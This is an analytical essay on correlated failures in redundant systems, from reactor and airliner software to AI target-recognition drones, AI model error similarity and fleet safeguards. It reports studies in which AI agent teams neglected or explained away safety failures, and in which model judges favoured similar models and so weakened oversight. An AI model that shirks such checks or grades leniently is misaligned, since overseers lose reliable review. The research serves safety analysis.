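Separately written programs can also be useful before anyone relies on them. In back-to-back testing, engineers run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Bishop reports that when researchers repeated the reactor project's tests this way, they found 31 of 33 separate faults. A similar test on the launch programs found only 18 of 27, perhaps partly because it counted a fault as found only when a majority of the versions outvoted the faulty one.

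AI agents have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, since an engineer can order fifty versions instead of hiring fifty programmers. In the 2026 experiment, the 18 programs with the circle mistake disagreed with the 30 others on 419 tests in a million. Anyone who compared them would have noticed the mistake and could have corrected it before choosing a program to use. Comparison can't reveal a mistake when every version gives the same wrong answer.

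### Voting rules for weapons

A weapon can err by attacking something it should not or by failing to attack a real threat. Designers can trade one error for the other by choosing how many programs have to agree before the weapon fires.

Suppose three target-recognition programs each mistake 1% of friendly vehicles for enemy ones and overlook 10% of enemy vehicles. The table gives the results for the drone as a whole, first with independent errors and then with errors confined to hard scenes. In the second case, 2% of the scenes with friendly vehicles and 20% of the scenes with enemy ones are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of error on a hard scene.

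| The drone fires if | Friendly vehicles attacked, independent errors | Enemy vehicles missed, independent errors | Friendly vehicles attacked, hard scenes | Enemy vehicles missed, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only program detects an enemy | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Any of three detects one | 3% | 0.1% | 1.75% | 2.5% |
| Two of three detect one | 0.03% | 2.8% | 1% | 10% |
| All three detect one | 0.0001% | 27% | 0.25% | 17.5% |

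Requiring all three programs to agree makes wrongful attacks 10,000 times rarer than with one program if errors are independent, but only four times rarer with hard scenes. That reduction may still be worth having, but a designer who assumed independence would badly overestimate the protection. The majority rule gives no protection in this example.

The best rule depends on what the drone is likely to meet. Suppose it sees 900 friendly vehicles and 100 enemy ones, and the errors occur in hard scenes. Moving from a majority rule to full agreement avoids about 7 wrongful attacks and misses 7 or 8 more enemies, so the stricter rule is better if a wrongful attack is even slightly worse than a missed enemy. But if the drone is defending a base against a mass attack and sees 100 friendly vehicles and 900 enemy ones, the stricter rule avoids less than one wrongful attack on average and misses 67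 or 68 more enemies. It would then be better only if a wrongful attack were more than about 90 times as bad as a missed enemy.

Many civilian systems avoid this problem because they have a safe state. When two separately written programs for railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden disagreed, the signals turned red. Bishop calls this a fail-safe pair and points out that it needs only one of the programs to be right. Holding fire is often a safe state for a drone looking for targets, but it is not safe for an air-defence battery with a missile approaching.

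Requiring all three programs to agree before the drone fires also makes it harder for an enemy to redirect the weapon but easier to disable it. A camouflage pattern can make the drone hold fire by fooling any one program, but an enemy has to fool all three to make it attack a friendly vehicle.

Voting also causes a problem when there are several acceptable answers. In Bishop's example, two trains are approaching a junction, and stopping either one is equally safe as long as the programs agree on which. Three programs choosing among a column of enemy trucks could each pick a different one, leaving no majority. Engineers can avoid this by having the programs vote on each truck separately. But every point where the programs must compare results forces their designs to be more alike.

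Drones that each use voting on board can still fail together. If a thousand drones each carry the same three programs, a scene that enough of the programs misclassify in one drone will cause the same error in every drone that sees it. Voting can lower the failure rate, but the remaining failures can be just as correlated across the fleet. A mixed fleet, in which different drones run different designs, addresses that correlation.

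### Different sensors

Three programs that analyse the same camera image can all fail when the sun is in the lens. Giving each program a different sensor is one way to apply Littlewood and Miller's result, since a scene that is hard for a camera may be easy for radar. A thermal camera can detect an engine's heat in the dark, radar can measure a vehicle's speed through fog, and a radio receiver can pick up a transmitter behind a wall.

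Nuclear engineers rely on this kind of difference. They can stop a reactor with control rods or with water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. They also put a concrete building around the reactor in case both methods fail. Bishop calls this functional diversity and argues that it may be better value than a second program for the same task, because it can also protect against a mistake in the requirements.

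Different kinds of sensors can still be unreliable at the same times. Around sunrise and sunset, a parked vehicle and the ground around it can have nearly the same temperature, which makes thermal images hard to read. The low sun dazzles ordinary cameras at about the same times. Suppose 2% of all scenes are hard for a camera program, 2% are hard for a thermal program, and each program independently misidentifies friendly vehicles in half of its hard scenes. If half of each program's hard scenes are hard for both, the programs are wrong together in 0.25% of all scenes. Two separately written camera programs with the same 2% of hard scenes would be wrong together in 0.5%, so using a second kind of sensor only halves the risk.

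Software that manages the sensors can also bring back a shared weakness. In the NASA experiment, programs had to detect broken sensors and ignore their readings. Two of the programs had different faults in the code for this, but both tended to fail when a sensor broke. If a single trained model combines the camera and thermal images, the drone again depends on one design, however many sensors it has. A bad rule about what counts as hostile will also make the drone misclassify targets, regardless of its sensors.

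### Flight computers in airliners

Engineers use design diversity in airliners, where lives depend on it. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. According to Knight and Leveson, the system continuously compared the programs' outputs and disconnected after a short delay if they differed by more than a set amount. The crew could land safely with the system disconnected.

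Airbus later used the same principle for its main flight controls. In the design that Bishop describes, one computer issues commands and a different one monitors it. If their outputs differ too much, that pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Ariane 5 also had a spare unit that could take over from a failed one, but both ran the same program.

Boeing's 777 depends more on different hardware. It has three main flight computers, each with three kinds of processor. Engineers wrote one source program and used different compilers for the different processors. This protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but any mistake in the source program will be in all nine processors.

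Canadian CANDU reactors have two separate shutdown mechanisms, each controlled by a different computer system. Either system can stop the reactor alone, so they don't need to compare answers. This suits a reactor because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but is otherwise safe. An equivalent for drones would be a separate system that can only prevent an attack, for example by blocking the weapon near a hospital. It could not correct a missed threat, but it could be much simpler than the targeting program because it would not need to choose targets.

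Target recognition is harder to protect with these methods than flight control. Two flight computers can compare their figures for the angle of a wing surface and ignore a difference of a fraction of a degree, but two recognition programs may have only the labels "tank" and "ambulance" to compare, and no formula for the right answer. Pilots can also take over an airliner when its computers disconnect, while a drone that has lost contact with its operators can only follow the rule its designers chose for disagreements.

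### Why testing cannot prove very low joint failure rates

American regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a figure by testing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the expected time to the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

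The estimated reliability of majority voting depends heavily on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, a rate engineers can check. If their failures are independent, the probability that a majority fails is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or one in a hundred million per hour. Without that assumption, the individual failure rates establish only that the hourly probability is between zero and about 1%.

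Engineers would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing any other very reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true figure is once in ten million. After a hundred years of testing, there is still a 92% chance that nobody has seen a joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the programs are independent and claim a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

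Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can show that programs do not fail independently, but only when the programs fail often enough to study. Finding no sign of correlation in those programs would not show that much more reliable ones fail independently.

A drone fleet may not need the reliability of an airliner. A developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a joint error to show with 95% confidence that two recognition programs jointly misidentify a friendly vehicle in fewer than one engagement in 100,000. Running that many trials is feasible in a simulator, and a large fleet could also collect many hours in the field, as long as the conditions are as varied as those of the next war.

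In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, so they don't have to wait for failures. They can rule out an overflow like Ariane 5's for every flight path in the specification. They can also prove that a drone never fires outside a permitted area, as long as its position reading is correct. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one that distinguishes every enemy truck from every ambulance in a camera image.

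## How similar the errors of AI models are

Using several trained models to recognise targets, or having one model check another, protects a fleet only if the models are wrong about different scenes. Researchers test this by giving two models the same inputs and counting how often both fail. They have tested exact copies, models from the same family and models from rival companies, but apparently not models used in weapons.

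### Copies of one model

Copies of an image classifier normally give the same picture the same label. Language models choose words with some randomness, so copies of one model can respond differently to the same prompt, as copies of GPT-3.5 did in the war game. Copies of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can differ for the same reason.

Random sampling makes copies of a model answer differently only on inputs where the model's answer varies from run to run. Suppose a model is wrong 4.5% of the time. If it errs 90% of the time on 5% of scenes and never on the rest, two copies shown the same scenes have a failure correlation of 0.90. If the same overall error rate comes from erring half the time on 9% of scenes and never on the rest, the correlation is 0.48.

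In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots along it. They ran each model three times on the same 300 images and used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely its runs agreed on which images it got right. Kappa equals the correlation between two runs' failures when both runs fail equally often. It ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. Even at 0.64, a thousand copies shown the same picture would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. The test mixed loosely and tightly wound spirals, which raises the figures somewhat, because most runs did well on the loose ones and badly on the tight ones.

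When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they listed the eight coloured dots in the same wrong order 42 to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though 40,320 orders were possible.

Drones in the field see different images, which makes their outputs differ more than random sampling does. This changes which drone errs at a given moment but has little effect on the kinds of mistakes they make. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) recorded which categories a vision-language model confused, such as one bird species with another, and then tested it on new images. Of its wrong answers on the new images, 94% repeated a confusion already recorded, and the 100 most common confusions accounted for 46%.

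### Object detectors in a simulated street

The measurements closest to targeting come from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They drove a simulated car through a town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart. They counted missed objects, wrong labels and false alarms as errors.

One small detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong about 19% of objects in the central camera's view. With the same detector on all five cameras, 10% of objects caused errors in every view. With five detectors of different designs on the central camera, 4% of objects caused errors in all five detectors. If five detectors each erred on 19% of objects and their errors were independent, all five would fail on about 0.03% of objects.

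The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the failure correlation for each pair of detectors. Let *b* be the share of objects that both get wrong and *u* the share that at least one gets wrong. Their average error rate is *e* = (*b* + *u*)/2, and if they err about equally often,

ρ ≈ (*b* − *e*²) / (*e*(1−*e*)).

| Pair | Both wrong | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n through two neighbouring cameras | 15.5% | 0.75 |
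| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 0.20 |

Replacing YOLOv8n with a later model of the same family helped hardly more than moving the camera 30 centimetres. SSD has a different design from the YOLO models but still shared most of their errors, so an army could not tell from a supplier's description whether two models would fail independently. FCOS and SSD had the lowest correlation of the 21 pairs tested. These estimates may understate the correlation for missed objects alone, because a false alarm from one detector counts as a success for the other.

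Less overlap in errors did not always make a system more accurate. On a standard accuracy score, the best single detector reached 0.588. Combining four different detectors and keeping any object that at least half of them found raised the score to 0.609, but adding a weak fifth detector lowered it to 0.559. With five cameras and one detector, every voting rule did worse than the central camera alone, partly because the outer cameras had a poorer view of the objects the researchers were counting.

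Different viewpoints may also help least with the mistakes that many models share. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) retested models on altered versions of images they had got wrong. Under one group of alterations, a model repeated its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three quarters of the other models had also given that answer for the original image, and 27% of the time if no more than a quarter had. Under a second group, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison does not control for the model's initial confidence, but it suggests that a second view of an image and a second model design can both fail on the same difficult cases.

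### Language models from rival companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

In the smaller group of models, two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match 33% of the time. In the larger group, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

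This measure differs from failure correlation because it leaves out how often two models fail together. It matters for voting because two models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right, while two that give different wrong answers may leave the vote undecided.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the simulation, 20 firms with the same job to fill each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models may have been right to agree on rejecting them.

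In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the probability minus the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. These correlations changed little when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training.

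With the average correlation of 0.77, the three models have an effective number of

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could never make the group count as more than 1.3 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent forecasters.

That comparison with people is unreliable, because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, averaging 40% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens. Spiro's figures therefore do not show that the three models reason alike. The correlation still means that averaging the three forecasts removes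 very little of the error, whatever its source.

### Why models err alike, and whether stronger ones do so more

Spiro suggests three reasons why models make similar errors: developers train them on much of the same internet text, adjust them with similar feedback from people, and nearly always use the transformer design. The models may learn people's mistakes from that text. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as the models later did, though this comparison covered only five topics.

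Kim and colleagues estimated that, in their larger group of models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base design with about 8. Both figures are modest compared with the gap between the average agreement of 42% and the 13% expected from guessing, so most of the agreement remained even between models from different companies.

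More accurate models also made more similar errors. In the smaller group, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 74%.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. CAPA is based on how far two models' agreement exceeds chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 95%, the excess is 13 points out of a possible 18, a similarity of 0.72. CAPA refines this calculation by also comparing how much probability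 each model assigns to each wrong answer.

The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar feedback training plays a part. A few models with a different internal design, called Mamba, did not seem to restore much variety. None of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because when the official answer is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

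Stronger models can err more alike and still fail together less often. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8% of inputs. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.7, are both wrong on 3.6%. The stronger pair is safer, but its second model removes only 28% of the first model's errors, compared with 56% in the weaker pair.

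Kim, Goel and Spiro mostly tested models that are now old. If the trend has continued, the remaining mistakes of current models from rival companies are even more similar, but the forecasts and exam questions from 2024 cannot show whether it has.

### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Jo and colleagues object that the usual baseline accounts for each model's accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. For example, two models might each get 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones wrong, on a test where half the questions are hard. Even if the models err independently within each group, their failure correlation is 0.21, because both fail more often on the hard questions. Eckhardt and Lee had earlier shown the same effect for separately written programs.

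Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two collections of exam answers that Kim's team had used, and estimated how difficult each question was. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That result has its own weakness, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. A question that all of them miss counts as hard, even if they miss it only because they trained on the same mistaken web page. This makes a shared blind spot hardest to detect when every available model has it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent, but they began to look correlated as models from other companies were added. The same happened with forty versions of one simple kind of model that predicted people's incomes.

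Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain all of the similarity. In the larger collection of exam answers, Jo and colleagues also found two clusters of models, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture, meaning that many decisions depend on one model or on models that make similar errors.

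Comparing models with people can help show whether the input or the models caused a shared error. If people also fail on an input, it is probably ambiguous, and if they find it easy, the models are at fault. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 photographs of skin that every model tested had misclassified, when chance would have produced between none and about three. It then compared the models' answers with dermatologists' assessments to see whether the images were the problem.

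In the spiral test, people listed the dots correctly on almost 99% of the most tightly wound spirals, while the six models did so on 0 to 48%. Five of the models, each from a different company, usually failed by jumping from one turn of the spiral to the next turn out. The sixth, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rarely made that mistake and had the best score, but it failed in other ways on about half of the images.

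On ordinary recognition tasks, people and models share some errors but not most. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses unusual images, reports kappa values of 0.15 to 0.45 between human and model errors. At a kappa of 0.3, one person and one model would count as about 1.5 independent judges, compared with 1.2 for the two YOLO detectors, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

The remedy depends on why the errors are correlated. If haze hides the markings on a truck, another model will not detect them either, and the drone needs a different sensor or a closer look. If every developer's training pictures lack that type of truck, new pictures or a human observer could help.

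### Training models to err differently

If models make the same errors because their developers used the same data, one remedy is to train each model on its own data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how well this can work for yes-or-no classifications. The goal is to have several models that are each accurate, with only a small chance that all of them are wrong about the same case.

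Let *q* be the chance that a model trained on one random data set is wrong about a particular case. If a developer trains *k* models on *k* separate data sets, the chance that all are wrong is *qᵏ*. If *q* is 10%, the chance that three models are all wrong is 0.1%, but training them takes three times as much data.

A cheaper method is to train several times on the same data with different random starting values. This works when the error arises by chance in training, because another run may avoid it. It does little when the data lack the necessary examples. Suppose an unusual friendly vehicle appears in one of every 10,000 pictures on average. A random collection of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of not including it, and then retraining on that collection can't teach any model what the vehicle looks like. The developer needs about 46,000 pictures to cut that chance to 1%, and about 69,000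 to cut it to 0.1%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every learning method in the worst case. The developer may have to multiply the data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of a joint failure on a particular case down to γ.

They also prove that retraining on the same data reliably helps if the learning method is stable. By this they mean that, with its random choices fixed, it gives the same answer about a case on nearly any data set from the same source. Let *r* be the chance that two such data sets produce different answers. If *q* is below one half, the chance that all *k* retrained models are wrong is at most

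(2*q* + √*r*)ᵏ,

except on an unlucky fraction of data sets no larger than √*r*. With *q* at 5% and *r* at 1%, three models all fail at most 0.8% of the time on at least 90% of data sets. Such stability is expensive, because the data required grow roughly with 1/*r*² or faster. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider splitting the data the better choice unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

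Splitting a fixed amount of training data between two models can help, even though each may be less accurate alone. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result for cases where one of the rules the method can learn is perfect. In those cases, the upper bound on how often two models trained on separate halves both err can be lower than the bound on how often one model trained on all the data errs.

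The theorems assume that the training data come from the same mix of situations in which the models will be used. If a military's images were all taken in summer, splitting them into parts would not add any snow or remove labelling mistakes. If developers adapted one large pretrained model to each part, the resulting models would also share a starting point, which the main theorems do not cover.

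### AI agents checking each other's work

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can miss a colleague's mistake, or notice it and not act.

A checker that makes similar errors to the model it checks will have difficulty noticing that model's mistakes. In Nagao and Machida's test, when one of the two YOLO detectors was wrong about an object, the other was also wrong in about 77% of cases, so it would catch fewer than one in four of the first one's mistakes. The figure was about 36% for FCOS and SSD, and would have been about 19% for independent detectors.

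Language models that grade other models have a similar weakness, in that they tend to give higher marks to models more like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine showed this bias, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the graded models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

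Kim and colleagues explain that a model that judges answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so it overrates weaker models that share its mistakes. It also marks down a better model when that model is right and the judge is wrong.

Agents that can notice a problem may still leave it to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

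The programs written by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models. How a model behaved on its own, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave elsewhere.

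Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Some treated the problem as another agent's job or explained it away. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the share of that gain explained by more testing, discovering and fixing.

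| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The manager put one programmer, the safety lead, in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. The manager also wrote the safety document before dividing up the task, and the document seems to have helped mainly by making everyone more cautious. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either, which resembles Snook's point about the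 Black Hawk shootdown that no one takes responsibility when everyone shares it.

Staying within an assigned task can be appropriate. An agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it dislikes something can also do damage, and developers train models to follow instructions closely. A team of drones would face the same tension if one found targets, another tracked them and a third fired. The third might not check a target's identification because that was another drone's task, but if it could overrule the others freely, its own mistakes would spread.

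The evidence comes only from Anthropic's models, and mostly from software tasks with deliberately conflicting goals. In the news task, the link between the agents' behaviour and the safety gap was clear only for Opus 4.7. A single agent could usually find the problems in these experiments by running the program, so a safety lead with the same model weights could find them too. But if the drones' model mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, a safety lead that runs the same model on the same picture will probably approve the shot.

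## Limiting shared failure in a fielded force

An army that can't find every blind spot in a model can still limit how many drones share one and how long they operate with it. It can divide the fleet among several designs, send new software to a few drones first, restrict what the drones carry and where they fly, and keep a reliable way to stop them. These measures all cost money or reduce fighting power, and in some cases the army would do better to buy one design and get very good at repairing it.

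### Four designs instead of one

Suppose an army needs 1,000 drones, and each available design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that will make all drones of that design fail in the first major battle. If the army buys only one design, it has a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet. Splitting the order equally among four designs reduces that chance to 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, if the flaws are independent.

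Partial failures become more common in exchange. The chance that at least one of the four designs fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. The average number of failures is ten with either fleet.

| Fleet of 1,000 | All fail | At least 500 fail | Any fail | Mean squared number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Two designs, independent flaws | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2% | 5,050 |
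| Four designs, independent flaws | 1 in 100 million | 0.06% | 3.9% | 2,600 |
| Four designs, correlation 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 6,300 |

The right number of designs depends on how many drones the army can lose and still hold its front. If it needs 600 of its 1,000 drones, two designs are worse than one, because a flaw in either leaves only 500. Four designs are much better, because a flaw in any one of them leaves 750. But if a single wrongful strike would start a war, a fleet with four designs is about four times as dangerous as a fleet with one.

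For *k* designs in equal numbers, each with flaw probability *p* and a correlation of ρ between any two designs' flaws, the mean squared number of failures is

*N*² × (*p*² + *p*(1−*p*)(1 + (*k*−1)ρ)/*k*).

At ρ = 0.5, no number of designs can bring this below about 5,050, the level two independent designs would reach. Correlation has a larger effect on the risk of total failure. If the four designs fail or survive together half the time and are independent otherwise, as in the table's last row, the chance of losing everything rises from one in a hundred million to one in 200.

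A correlation of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic, since different object detectors in the simulated street had error correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, although those were errors on single objects and not flaws that disable a whole design. Shared hardware can also make different designs fail together. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that mass production of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives do not yet exist. If four American makers all use the same Chinese part, any fault in it will be in all four makers' drones.

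The damage from a shared flaw also depends on where the army puts each design. If each of four sectors has its own design, a flaw in one design disables every drone in one sector, and the enemy can attack there. If the army mixes the designs equally in every sector, each sector loses a quarter of its drones. Mixing is safer in battle but makes supply harder, because every base needs parts and mechanics for all four designs.

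### What variety costs

The main drawback of using several designs is probably that each gets less testing. An army with a fixed test budget can give each of four designs only a quarter of the trials it would have given one. If that makes a flaw four times as likely to get through, each design has a 4% chance of a flaw, and the mean squared number of failures rises to about 11,200. That is slightly worse than for the single well-tested design, even though the four designs' flaws are independent. If testing has diminishing returns, and a quarter of the trials only doubles the chance of a flaw, to 2%, the figure is about 5,300.

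The army also has to accept designs that it did not think were the best. If the best design has a 1% chance of a flaw and the other three all have the same higher chance, the mixed fleet does less squared harm than the uniform one until that higher chance reaches about 4.5%. At that point, the mixed fleet would lose 36 drones on average, compared with ten for the uniform fleet. If the correlation between flaws is 0.5, the limit for the weaker designs is only about 1.8%.

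Spare parts are a smaller, predictable problem. A fleet of one design that breaks 100 motors a month at random needs about 20 extra in stock to cover most bad months. If the fleet is split among four designs that break 25 each, each design needs about 10 extra, so the army must stock about 40 extra motors instead of 20. It must also train its mechanics on three more drones or hire more mechanics.

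Designs can also interact badly. One model may classify another's evasive turn as an attack, or two collision-avoidance systems may keep steering into each other's way. Four designs make six pairs to check, and ten make 45. If each of the six pairs has a 0.5% chance of a fault that makes both designs fail, the mean squared number of failures rises from 2,600 back to about 10,000. Steckler recommends clear minimum requirements for how military systems work together, which would help, though a common standard also adds another way for all the designs to fail together.

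More suppliers mean more places for a spy or a hacker to get in. An enemy can disable some of the drones by getting into whichever of the four companies has the weakest security, but to disable most of them it has to get into several companies, which is much harder.

### Sending updates to a few machines first

Staged release means sending new software to a few units first, and to the rest only if it works on those. It can be used even when every unit has the same design. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update without staging it, and millions of Windows computers crashed.

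CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company already let customers stay a version or two behind on its main program, but the file was one of the smaller updates describing new attack methods, which went to every customer at once.

According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, the fault was months old. Its program supplied 20 values, but a new type of file could refer to 21. Earlier files had never checked the last value. The July file did, and computers crashed as soon as they read it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for these files too.

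Releasing a new version in stages reduces the number of weapons that can fail before somebody notices. This works best for faults that appear immediately. If a new version gives each drone a 1% chance a day of an obvious failure, ten drones flying it for a week have about a 50% chance of revealing the problem, and a hundred drones have a 99.9% chance. But testing more drones in summer won't reveal a fault that occurs only in snow. The first group should therefore come from many different places, not just the base nearest the developer.

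If enemy engineers find a weakness in the new version while only a hundred drones have it, they may do better to wait until the other 900 have been updated before exploiting it.

The main drawback of releasing updates in stages is delay. CrowdStrike sent its small files out fast because they helped customers recognise new attacks, and drones need quick updates for a similar reason. If a new weapon has about two weeks of peak effectiveness before countermeasures appear, as Patt reported from Ukraine, two stages of a week each would use up all of that time. An army could reasonably take hours to release an urgent change to a radio and weeks to release a change to the rules for choosing targets.

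### Who approves an update

An army can also require someone other than the developer to test and approve each update. This makes a bad update less likely to reach the fleet, though it doesn't reduce the damage if one does. If 1% of updates have a serious fault and the tester catches nine in ten of those, one in 1,000 updates will reach the fleet with a serious fault.

The tester has to look for different things than the developer did, though. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the company's file because it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. A military tester is more likely to catch what the developer missed by installing the update on a few real drones and flying them than by rerunning the developer's tests.

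As with sensitive orders, a drone's software updates could require more than one signature, in this case the developer's and the tester's. Two signatures slow down urgent repairs, so the army would need testers on duty at night and a rule for emergencies. An attacker will then try to exploit the emergency rule.

### Limits on number, area, time and ammunition

Caps limit the damage even when nobody has found the fault. The thousand drones used earlier to illustrate Scharre's idea of damage potential each carry four missiles and can fire two an hour. If their flights last longer than two hours, they can fire 4,000 wrong shots. The table shows how much each measure would reduce that number.

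| Measure | Most wrong shots possible |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Flights of one hour | 2,000 |
| Only 250 drones in the air | 1,000 |
| One missile per drone | 1,000 |
| A stop command that reaches every drone after 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| The same command, but 100 drones never receive it | 1,300 |
| 250 drones with one missile each | 250 |

A limit on area reduces the number of wrong targets within reach. If the drones can fire only inside a box that contains 40 friendly vehicles, they can destroy at most 40, however many missiles they carry. Scharre counts the setting as part of a system's "inherent hazard", the harm the system could do by performing its task wrongly. He thought that even in 2016, autonomous weapons could probably be lawful in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if their users restricted them tightly enough in time and space.

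Physical caps are more dependable than caps that rely on navigation or software. A drone has to know where it is to stay inside a permitted area, so an enemy who feeds it a false satellite signal can lead it outside. A timer in the software can fail along with the rest of the software. But no fault or hacker can make a drone fire a second missile if it took off with only one, or keep a battery-powered drone in the air long after its battery is flat.

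An army can easily undo a cap by accident. If it cuts each drone's load from four missiles to one and then buys four times as many drones, it is back at 4,000 shots. A limit of 250 drones in the air at once slows the harm from a fault that goes unnoticed for a week, but it does not limit the total, because fresh drones keep replacing those that have landed.

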